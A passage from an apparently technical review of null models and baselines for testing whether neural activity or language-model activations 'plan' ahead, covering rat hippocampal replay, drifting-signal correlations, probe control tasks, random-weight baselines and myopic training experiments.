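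They compared the sequence scores of the bursts with scores after shuffling time bins, and did the same for recordings made from six rats just before their first run on a W-shaped track. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.078 in the rats, which means that at the score where the real and shuffled events differed most, the share of events above that score was 7.8 percentage points higher in the real data. The probability of such a gap by chance was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, but even a small effect can give a very low probability when there are many events. In the simulation the statistic was 0.29, nearly four times as large, even though the sleeping network had no information about the track.

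This happens because a neuron that fires excites others in its cluster, and they excite one another. After a few tens of milliseconds, activity may spread through shared neurons into a second cluster. Because neurons in a cluster have similar place fields, the decoded position stays in one region for a while and then moves to another. Activity spreads everywhere at once if the clusters overlap too much, and never leaves the first cluster if they overlap too little.

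Breffle and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping neurons' identities before decoding. Preplay disappeared when they swapped identities across the whole network. When they swapped only neurons that belonged to the same single cluster, the result was statistically indistinguishable from the original, so the exact order of individual neurons mattered little. In bursts that activated three clusters, even the order of the clusters matched the track no more often than chance.

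The same bursts also preplayed other tracks. The researchers simulated a second environment by changing the inputs, which gave the neurons almost unrelated place fields. As a group, the bursts matched routes in both environments about equally well, but an individual burst could favour one route. One example scored higher than 99% of its shuffled copies when decoded with the fields for one route, but the figures for the other three routes were 78%, 45% and 63%. If the researchers had simulated only the first environment, they might have taken that burst for a preview of that environment.

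In the simulation, the time-bin test detected a real relationship. Neurons that fired together in sleep later had similar place fields, because their clusters caused both. The test found nothing when neuron identities were randomized, so smooth firing alone does not explain its result. Preplay of this kind is therefore not an artefact, but it does not amount to knowledge of a future track.

The recordings from real rats are harder to interpret. When Wu and Wei shuffled neuron identities, the structure before the run did not weaken significantly, whereas a similar step in the simulation abolished the effect. The weak preplay in their recordings could therefore come from smooth firing alone, or from clusters whose influence is too weak for that test to detect. Real but unlearned structure remains a plausible explanation for part of the evidence. A useful further control would decode the same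 rest activity with place fields from tracks that the animal visits only much later, or from simulated tracks. If those place fields did as well as the ones from the next track, the sequences would contain no specific information about the next track.

### Unrelated signals that change slowly

Like repeated bursts, slow changes in a signal can leave a large data set with few independent observations, because each measurement resembles the one before. Two slowly changing signals often correlate even when they are unrelated. For example, a neuron's firing may gradually rise over an hour as an electrode shifts, while an animal gradually learns which lever gives a reward. A standard test may then show a strong relationship between the firing and the learning, because both increased over the hour.

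Neuroscientists face this problem when they search for action-value neurons, cells whose firing is supposed to track the reward an animal expects from an action. Suppose that a rat presses a lever on every trial, receives a reward $R_t$ at random, and adjusts its estimate of the lever's value by a tenth of the error:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + 0.1(R_t - V_t) = 0.9V_t + 0.1R_t.$$

The value on one trial has a correlation of 0.9 with the value on the next. Now take a neuron that ignores the lever but whose firing rate happens to be just as persistent. If $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between successive trials for the two signals, and each fades geometrically as the trials get further apart, the correlation $r$ measured over $N$ trials has a variance of about

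$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}(ab)^{|k|} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.$$

A standard test assumes that the trials are independent, which makes the variance $1/N$. With $a = b = 0.9$, the true variance is about 9.5 times as large, so the test produces false positives about 53% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With $a = b = 0.5$, the rate is still about 13%. Recording for longer doesn't lower the rate, because the threshold for significance shrinks as fast as the chance correlations.

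Shuffling the trials doesn't help either, because it removes the slow change that produces the accidental correlations. A better null model pairs the neuron with the lever values from other sessions. Those values change just as slowly but cannot have influenced the neuron on that day. Trimper and colleagues used the same idea when they matched place cells with grid cells from different rats.

Those who believe a neuron represents value reasonably reply that learned values change slowly, so a test that allows for slow change will miss many genuine value neurons. In the example, 300 trials carry only about as much information as 31 independent ones, so a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.35 to be significant, instead of 0.11. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.25 would usually fail. Comparing a neuron's activity with values from other sessions can also be too strict. If the animal tires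 towards the end of every session and rewards always become scarcer at the same time, the neuron will also correlate with values from other days. Often the only remedy is a different experiment, such as one in which a cue sets the value of each choice afresh on every trial.

Persistent activity can also look like replay. Some researchers had reported that in many sharp-wave ripples the decoded position barely moves, as if the animal were thinking of one place. In Wu and Wei's data, the decoded position stayed still for more than 50 milliseconds in 53% of ripples during awake pauses. The figure was 56% after they shuffled the time bins, and 44% after either of the other two shuffles. They suspect that a few neurons that fire throughout a ripple can hold the decoded position in place, especially where many place fields lie close together. A small excess over the shuffled data remained in sleep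 after the run, so some of these events may be genuine.

A dispute about how the brain processes speech most resembles the problem of future words in language models. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues found that a numerical representation of a word could account for some of a listener's brain activity before the word began. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. But the words in a story depend on one another. "Salt and" usually comes before "pepper", so a representation of "pepper" will contain some information about "salt and". It can therefore match the brain's response to hearing "salt and", even if the brain isn't predicting "pepper".

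Schönmann and colleagues examined this alternative in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding during natural listening*, using two sets of magnetic recordings of listeners' brains. They applied the same test to two systems that make no predictions, and both passed. The usual corrections did not solve the problem, according to *Language Models*, a commentary on the work. One correction subtracts from a word's representation whatever a neighbouring word can account for, but the dependencies in natural speech remained.

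These results show that the early signal is not evidence of prediction by itself, since systems that cannot predict also produce it. The brain may still make predictions. There is plenty of reason to think that listeners anticipate words, and a brain that did so might produce the same signal. Text data call for the same caution, because a thousand neighbouring tokens from one article share a subject and a style, and so give a probe far fewer independent examples than a thousand tokens from different articles.

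### Whether replay is a plan or a memory

Many replays after experience pass every shuffle test that Wu and Wei tried, so the main disagreement is now about what the sequences are for, not whether they exist. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) lists several possibilities: replay may help store a memory, retrieve one to guide what the animal does next, or incidentally reflect groups of cells that already existed.

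Some of the best evidence for planning comes from rats navigating to a known goal in open space. Before they set off, their place cells often fired in sequences that led from their current location to the goal, and these sequences predicted the path they then took. This happened even when the rats had not previously faced that combination of start and goal, so exact replay of a single earlier journey could not easily explain it.

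In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) tested whether rats would also preplay a place they had seen but never entered. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track while a barrier kept them out of both arms. The researchers then put food at the end of one arm, in full view of the rats. After a rest of at least an hour, they removed the barrier and let the rats explore so that they could map the place fields in both arms.

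During that rest, 7.37% of the bursts matched the order of the fields on the arm with food, compared with a chance level of 4.86%. The figure for the other arm was 4.41%, not significantly above chance. The rats had not preplayed the food arm during an earlier rest, before they had seen the track. The null model was fairly demanding, because the researchers counted only each cell's first spike in a burst and then shuffled the cells' identities. A separate analysis with a position decoder gave nearly the same percentages.

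When the barrier came down, every rat turned first towards the arm where it had seen food. The rats may have planned the trip while they rested, but the sight of the food could also have caused both the preplay and the choice, without the preplay affecting the choice. Since all four rats chose the same way, the experiment could not show whether a rat with different preplay would have gone elsewhere. The rats that had taken more interest in the food arm preplayed it more, but with four animals even a perfect rank correlation is not statistically significant.

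Individual events are even weaker evidence. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues counted 120 matches to the food arm among 1,628 bursts, when chance would have produced about 79, so roughly two thirds of the events they labelled preplay were probably accidental. The routes also led away from the food as often as towards it. The researchers suggest that a rat might simulate the way there and then evaluate it backwards, or might be planning its return. They also leave open the less deliberate possibility that an arm that matters to the rat recruits an existing group of cells more effectively.

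A replay sequence can resemble a plan just because of where it starts. Pfeiffer notes that replay during awake pauses tends to begin at the animal's current location. Its next journey has to begin there too. On a straight track with a reward at each end, a rat that has reached one end has only one way to go, so almost any replay that starts from its position will cover the route ahead.

Pfeiffer describes a simple mechanism that would produce such sequences without any goal. Five groups of cells, A to E, might have fields spread along the track from one end to the other. As the rat runs, neighbouring groups fire close together in time, and the connections between them grow stronger in both directions. Experiments on slices of the hippocampus have found this two-way strengthening. When the rat stops at the far end, the sights and smells there excite group E, and activity spreads along the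 strengthened connections to D, C, B and A. The sequence retraces the rat's run in reverse, which is also its route back, so a decoder would predict the rat's next movement very well even though the process involves no choice.

Replay can represent places outside the animal's current environment. While rats paused in one environment, Karlsson and Frank recorded sequences from another that the rats had explored earlier. These sequences look more like memories than plans for the next few seconds, though they do not exclude planning at other times. In the open-field experiments, the rats remembered where the goal was, so a sequence that led to it must have drawn on memory whether or not it guided the rat.

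The function of hippocampal reactivation may depend on the task. Jiang, Xu and Dudman (2022), in *Hippocampal representations of foraging trajectories depend upon spatial context*, trained mice both to walk to a hidden target in an arena and to move a joystick towards a virtual one. In the arena, the synchronous reactivation of hippocampal cells represented the path just taken and was important for evaluating it. In the joystick task, it related to what came next and was important for starting the movement. Some of the same animals showed both patterns. If the function does depend on the task, evidence that reactivation serves as a plan in one task doesn't show that it does so in another, and the appearance of a reactivation event is a poor guide to its function.

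To learn whether a replayed sequence guides a choice, researchers need to distinguish planning from memory. They could compare trials in which an animal has the same starting point and reward history but goes on to choose different destinations. A sequence that reflects a plan should differ between those trials, while one that reflects a memory of the last reward should not. Even if the sequences differed, a third factor, such as the animal's mood or a glance to one side, could have affected both the replay and the choice.

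Interventions on the brain have not yet settled the dispute. Stimulating the brain to disrupt sharp-wave ripples impairs spatial learning, which suggests that something in the ripples is useful. But Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note in a 2018 review that the stimulation interrupts the whole ripple, not just the replay within it, and may damage existing memories. A stronger test would change only the route a ripple represents and check whether the animal takes a different path.

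## Choosing baselines for a probe of future words

A language model computes its activations from the text so far, so a probe of them cannot beat the best possible prediction from that text. This limits what any baseline can show. A recording from a rat's brain, by contrast, can improve on the best prediction from everything the rat can currently see, because it can reflect hunger or the memory of yesterday's route.

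### Everything in the activations comes from the text

Let $x$ be the whole text up to some point, including any instructions hidden from the user. Let $h$ be an activation at that point and $y$ the words that come later. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, and the conditional mutual information $I(h;y\mid x)$ measures how much $h$ reveals about $y$ to someone who already knows $x$. A given model always computes the same $h$ from the same $x$, so knowing $x$ leaves no uncertainty about $h$:

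$$\begin{aligned} I(h;y\mid x) &= H(h\mid x) - H(h\mid x,y)\\ &= 0 - 0 = 0. \end{aligned}$$

This holds even if the program picks tokens at random, because the random draw comes after the model has computed $h$. It also holds if the model plans, because the model would have computed a plan to write "rabbit" from $x$, and anyone with the text, a copy of the model and enough time could compute the same plan.

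Because a model computes its activations from the text, a probe can never show that they contain information about the future that the text lacks. If the probe beats a baseline that uses the text, the baseline either had less of the text or made worse use of it. The comparison shows only how easily a probe can predict future words from the activations.

A linear probe might predict a rhyme from the activations and fail completely on the raw tokens, because the model has already done computation that the probe could not do. This difference is still worth measuring, but it doesn't establish planning, since either an early representation of the rhyme or a good summary of the poem's subject would produce it.

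### Chance, common words and topic

The table lists the main baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What the probe has to beat | What could still explain a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same probe, trained on later words from random other texts | Any real link between a text and its later words |
| Word frequency | The commonest word, or the commonest word after the present one | Longer phrases, grammar and subject |
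| Shuffle within topics | The same probe, trained on later words from other texts on the same subject | Anything in the text besides its subject |
| Control task | The same probe, trained on arbitrary answers that it can only memorise | Subject, phrasing and anything else that is easy to read from the activations |
| Random weights | The same probe on an untrained copy of the network | Anything that training makes easier to read, planned or not |
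| Text only | A capable predictor that reads the same text, or a probe on another model's activations | The model's own habits of phrasing, or a weak predictor |
| Wrong text | The same decoder, given activations from a closely matched text | Differences that the matching missed |

Suppose half the texts in a set are about the sea and half are about farms. The word "fish" appears five words later in 80% of the sea texts and 10% of the farm texts, or 45% overall. Always guessing that it won't appear is right 55% of the time. A probe that reads only the topic will predict "fish" for every sea text and no farm text. It is correct for 80% of the sea texts and 90% of the farm texts, so it scores 85%.

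For a full shuffle, a researcher gives each text the answer from a randomly chosen other text, then retrains and retests the probe. The shuffled answers no longer depend on the topic, so the retrained probe can learn only that "fish" is more often absent than present, and it scores about 55%. The original probe beats this baseline by about 30 points. In a shuffle within topics, sea texts swap answers only with other sea texts, and farm texts only with other farm texts. "Fish" still follows 80% of the sea texts, so the retrained probe scores 85%, the same as the original. The gain over this baseline is zero, as it should be for a probe that detects only the topic.

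Beating the within-topic shuffle wouldn't prove there was a plan either. Suppose two thirds of the sea texts mention a net, and "fish" follows in all of those and in 40% of the rest. A probe that reads both the topic and the net will score about 88%, three points above the shuffle baseline, even though the only extra information it uses is a word already in the text. Researchers could match the texts on nets as well, and then on the next clue. If they eventually matched the whole text, every activation in a group would be identical and shuffling the answers within the group would change nothing, which is the zero-information result in practice.

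Accuracy can also miss information in the activations. If only half of the sea texts mention a net, and "fish" follows in all of those and in 60% of the rest, the best guess is "fish" either way. Accuracy stays at 85%, although the activations now distinguish texts where "fish" is certain from texts where it is only 60% likely. A score based on probabilities or rankings would detect the difference. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report an example with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a test of whether it could recognise sycophancy, the oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and it scored 0.83 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

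Shuffling within matched groups can remove shortcuts other than topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. When the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, all 50 probes at the layers they focused on still beat their shuffled counterparts. The average margin was between 0.26 and 0.28 on the same ranking measure, so position did not fully explain the probes' performance.

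### What a probe can memorise

Probes can also succeed by learning the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them accurately only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

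Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels, but it also scored 92.8% on the random ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

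Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were over five points more selective on the second. A likely reason is that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

A control task for future words could pair each present word with an arbitrary later one, so that "boat" always goes with "Tuesday". A probe that learns these pairs could also learn on its own that "New" goes with "York". Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When it is low, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers can't tell whether the probe has used relevant structure or something spurious.

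High selectivity does not show that a model is planning, though. The topic probe in the fish example would fail a control task almost completely, because the topic doesn't identify the present word, and so the probe would look highly selective. A high control score doesn't always count against a probe either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it got 74.48% of the random part-of-speech labels right. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

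### Testing hundreds of layers and positions

Researchers usually train more than one probe. If they test 48 layers at each of ten positions before the word of interest, they run 480 tests. At a 5% threshold, they should expect $480 \times 0.05 = 24$ false hits even if no activation predicts the word better than the baseline. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so false hits tend to cluster and can look like a band of layers devoted to planning.

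Dividing the threshold by the number of tests gives about 0.0001, which is safe but often too strict when the tests overlap this much. The lower threshold also requires a lot of computation. The smallest p-value possible with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching that threshold takes at least 9,599 shuffles.

A better correction compares the best real score with the best score in each shuffle. In each of 1,000 rounds, the researcher shuffles the answers once, trains all 480 probes on the same shuffled answers, and keeps the highest score. If the best real probe scores 68% and 30 of the shuffled rounds produced a best score at least that high, the corrected probability is $(1+30)/(1{,}000+1)$, or about 0.03. This procedure searches the shuffled data as thoroughly as the real data and preserves the resemblance between layers. If some positions are easier or noisier than others, the researcher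 needs to put the scores on a common scale first, or the noisiest position will supply most of the maximums. Each round should also cover every other choice the researcher tried, such as the type of probe.

The correction deals only with the number of tests. With a full label shuffle, the topic probe for "fish" would still pass easily.

Researchers need to keep related texts together when they split the data into training and test sets and when they shuffle it. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages, 20 from each of 50 articles, and the later word appears after every passage in half of the articles and after none in the other half. If passages from the same article are in both the training and test sets, the probe can identify the article and predict the label it learned for that article. Putting each article entirely in one set prevents this.

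Shuffling the passages one by one also sets the threshold for beating chance too low, at about 53%, because it treats them as 1,000 independent cases. A probe that detects only features shared by a whole article makes the same guess for all 20 passages from that article, and is right or wrong about all of them together. That leaves 50 independent cases, so the threshold should be about 62%. Shuffling each article's answers as a block gives the correct threshold. The same applies to several continuations of one prompt, or to poems built on one template. Slowly drifting signals make neural recordings misleading for a similar reason.

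### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the photographs' emotional content, because they tested many spots without correcting for how many they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in the language model BERT after replacing all its trained weights with random ones.

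The paper's demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over all the tokens and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at the 5% level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance, even though the network was untrained. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the individual correlations to survive a correction.

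The more troublesome cases are large effects that no such correction would remove. An untrained network still turns each word into its own distinctive vector, so a probe can learn for itself that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The paper therefore proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the score from the trained network and $T_b$ the score from copy $b$, the estimated probability is

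$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach a probability just below 0.05. The researchers used 100 and applied the test to three kinds of probe.

With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In the last experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small open model. For the random baseline, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the end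 of the network they were clearly better than the random layers.

A model can fail this test even when its activations contain the information. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the word vectors. A probe can also find sentiment in the trained BERT, but this probe could find it about as easily in a random network.

A probe should predict later words better from a trained model's activations than from those of copies with random weights, even if the trained model never plans. Learning to predict the next token makes grammar, subject and stock phrases easier to read from the activations, and these help predict later words.

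Researchers had earlier used this check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how researchers found in 2018 that many methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights were randomised or it was trained on shuffled labels. A simple edge detector often produced a similar image too.

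*The Dead Salmons* also responds to the view that better methods, not more statistics, will solve the problem. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. It doesn't dispute the view that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it, but points out that the evidence would still have to single out that algorithm from its rivals.

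Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful, and their view has some force for probes of future words. A monitor that warns of a dangerous word five tokens early may not need to tell whether the model has planned the word or the topic merely makes it likely. But the paper argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model. Moreover, a monitor that relies on the topic will fail when a model reaches the same word from an unfamiliar subject.

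Other critics would treat explanations as descriptive statistics and leave out causes. The paper accepts this for claims about what researchers can observe, but not for claims about what a component does. Saying that a later word is decodable is a descriptive claim. No baseline on this list can establish that the model has planned the word, because that is a causal claim.

### Future Lens and its text baseline

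Pal and colleagues used only one text baseline in *Future Lens*, a table of common token pairs. Their best decoder was GPT-J itself. They ran the model a second time on a short trained prompt instead of the original text, and transplanted a single activation from the first run into the second. To predict "York", they also gave the second run the real token "New". For tokens further ahead, they gave it all the real tokens in between.

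The table of pairs, compiled from 900,000 documents, is a reasonable check on whether "New" alone is enough to predict "York", but a weak check on how well GPT-J can predict later words from the intervening tokens and a rough idea of the subject. A fairer baseline would use the same trained prompt and intervening tokens but leave out the transplanted activation. A stricter one would transplant an activation from another text on the same subject. The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

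The gap between the decoder's 48% accuracy and the table's 20% is much too large to be an accident of testing 28 layers on 1,000 tokens. Linear probes that received only the activation, without the intervening tokens, scored about 25 points lower than the best decoder but still beat the table of pairs on the token after next. Nearby words are therefore easy to read from GPT-J's activations.

The best decoder predicted later tokens most accurately from middle-layer activations, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. This could mean that the middle layers prepare later words, or that they hold the fullest summary of the text before the last layers narrow it down to one token.

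Running a different language model over the same texts and training a probe on its activations would help to separate these possibilities. If that probe predicted GPT-J's later words as well as a probe on GPT-J's own activations, the signal would be something that any capable language model extracts from the text. If the probe on GPT-J's activations did better, that would suggest the signal includes something particular to GPT-J, although this might only be the phrases it tends to use.

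### Decoders that write out the future

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode a whole paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One of their decoders moves the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and generates text from there. The other maps the activations linearly to an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a passage, which a separate model turns into text. The table gives the average similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote.

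| What produced the text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The model with an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations moved into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| An empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Activations mapped to an embedding | 0.55 |
| The model with all the preceding text | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. By this definition, the topic probe for "fish" would also have found a plan. They acknowledge that a complex probe might use correlations to infer plans that aren't there.

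The empty prompt gives no hint of the subject, so it is about as weak a baseline as a full label shuffle. The original prompts specified a title and a list of topics, so activations that carried those would easily beat it. The results fit this explanation. When another language model graded the paragraphs, 76% of those from the linear map were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details backed by some supporting facts. The decoder that moved activations directly scored 43% on subject and 15% on details. With all the preceding text, the model scored 99% on subject and 79% on details.

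The obvious missing baseline is the same linear map applied to an embedding of the preceding text. Another would compare each decoded paragraph with other paragraphs from the same document. If the decoded paragraph resembled those as closely as it resembled the actual next paragraph, the decoder would have recovered only the document's subject.

A further experiment gives better evidence of a change at the paragraph break. Gemma-2-9B wrote about two assigned topics, one after the other. The average similarity between text decoded from its activations and the second topic rose from 0.12 before the blank line to 0.48 at the blank line. The assignment had been in the text all along, so new information can't explain the rise. The next topic seems to become easy to decode when the model is about to write about it. That could be the start of a plan for the paragraph, or just the retrieval of an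 instruction.

Decoders that are themselves language models, often called verbalisers, can also answer using facts they learned in training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested verbalisers on factual questions, such as the currency of a country named in the text. A verbaliser trained to read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% correct. The same model also averaged 64% when given the text instead of the activations.

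Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy did at least as well as the verbaliser on four of the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering the questions from it, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a verbaliser on the biographies of invented people, then used it to read the activations of a model that had not been trained on them. Those activations should not have contained the biographical facts, but the verbaliser still gave the right answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question, apparently by recognising the name and drawing on its own training. The questions were about facts rather than future words, but a verbaliser could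 guess the end of a sentence in the same way.

To create training questions, Bauer and colleagues had another language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. They wanted the answer to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly available in its activations. They also report that an oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 when asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, using activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower with the full text. But the oracle had been specially trained to answer questions, while the text reader had not. A fairer comparison would train both on the same questions.

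The most developed of these methods comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The method trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and Opus then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

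The description may reflect a plan, but a reader who knew only about the carrot and the words "grab it" might also guess "rabbit". The describing model starts as a copy of Opus and is first trained to summarize the preceding text from activations. It also invents quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests.

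They also edited the description to mention a mouse, turned the change into a steering vector and applied it at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the vector affected what Opus wrote. But they had also replaced the carrots in the description with cheese. The vector may have altered Opus's representation of the poem's subject, and a poem about cheese might well end with "mouse".

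Another case from the same work is harder to explain as a guess from the text. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the language of the answer well before it began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. An ordinary reader of an English prompt would be unlikely to predict an answer in Russian, but a describing model that began as a copy of Opus might share the habit and so predict the language from the text.

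Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the target model and the verbaliser would respond differently, and checking whether the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the target model's activations. For future words, the input could be a couplet that the target model ends with "mouse" but the verbaliser, given only the text, would end with "rabbit". If the verbaliser answered "mouse" after receiving the activations, its answer would reflect something specific to the target model, which could be a plan or just a preference for certain words.

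## How training shows where features about the future come from

All the baselines for a probe use a model that has already been trained. Researchers can also change how a model is trained and check which features about later tokens still develop. If a feature develops even when training gives the model no credit for preparing for later tokens, such credit can't have produced it.

### How a later word trains an earlier activation

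During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in existing text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. The training program then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would change the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

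Each loss measures the prediction of a single token, but it also depends on activations at earlier positions, because attention reads them. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the token after "Tower" is almost certainly "is", so knowing the tower's location doesn't help until the model has to predict "Paris" at "in". If attention at "in" reads the activation at "Tower", the loss for "Paris" sends a gradient back through attention and trains the model to store the location at "Tower". The example follows *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), which adds that a model with limited capacity may give up some accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a harder one.

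To write this down, it helps to treat the weights at each position $i$ as a separate set $\theta_i$, although a transformer uses the same weights everywhere. If $\ell_j$ is the average loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla L = \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i} \right).$$

The term $\partial \ell_i/\partial \theta_i$ trains position $i$ to predict its own next token. The sum over later positions trains it to compute information that helps those positions predict theirs.

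Training on existing text does not reward a model for choosing words that lead to a goal. A prediction at one position cannot change what comes next, so the model gains nothing by favouring a token that would make the rest easier to predict. But it can learn to imitate writers who plan. A poet chooses the words of a line so that it can end on a rhyme, and a model that guesses the rhyme early will predict those words better. An early representation of the rhyme then helps predict the next token, so the model could learn it without any gradient from later positions.

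### Training without the later gradients

In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed two competing explanations of why activations predict later tokens. The predictive information could be a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs) or preparation for later tokens (pre-caching).

To test these, they trained models myopically, which means removing the sum over later positions from the gradient. A later position can still read earlier activations, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so the later loss can only improve how the model uses them at that position, not how it computes them.

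A set of weights $\tilde\theta$ is myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

In words, if every earlier position keeps the weights $\tilde\theta$, no other weights at the current position would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest total loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same design can reach:

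$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} L(\tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta} L(\theta).$$

A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough, while a large gap means the task requires pre-caching. Researchers estimate the gap by training one model of each kind and subtracting their losses, so the estimate also includes any difference in how well the two training runs went.

An ordinary model could pre-cache heavily and still show a small gap if it lost about as much on present tokens as it gained on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore froze an ordinary model and trained a second one to predict each next token while reading the frozen model's activations at all earlier positions. The second model's training doesn't reward preparing for later tokens, so its advantage over the ordinary model, called the local myopia bonus, measures how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on present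 tokens.

### Tasks that reward preparation

For a task where preparation clearly pays, the researchers gave small two-layer transformers a sequence of random numbers $x_n$. At each position the correct output was usually just $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it was

$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

A second input determined which of the two outputs the model had to give. The convenient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as each number arrives, then add up the ten stored values at later positions. Computing the sine never helps with the output at its own position. Without stored values, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once.

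| Probability $p$ of needing the sum | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

These losses are divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, and the myopic models did little or no better. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines even when $p = 0.01$, where the chance that none of the next ten outputs will depend on a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

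Linear probes confirmed that the model stored the sine values. At this setting, $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation (less than $10^{-20}$), so the probes could not have computed the sine from the input themselves, which is a common concern with probing.

The researchers found a similar gap when they trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, to multiply whole numbers. When one number had four digits and the other eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the products right and the myopic model got 26%. Both models were nearly perfect on easier problems and failed on the hardest ones.

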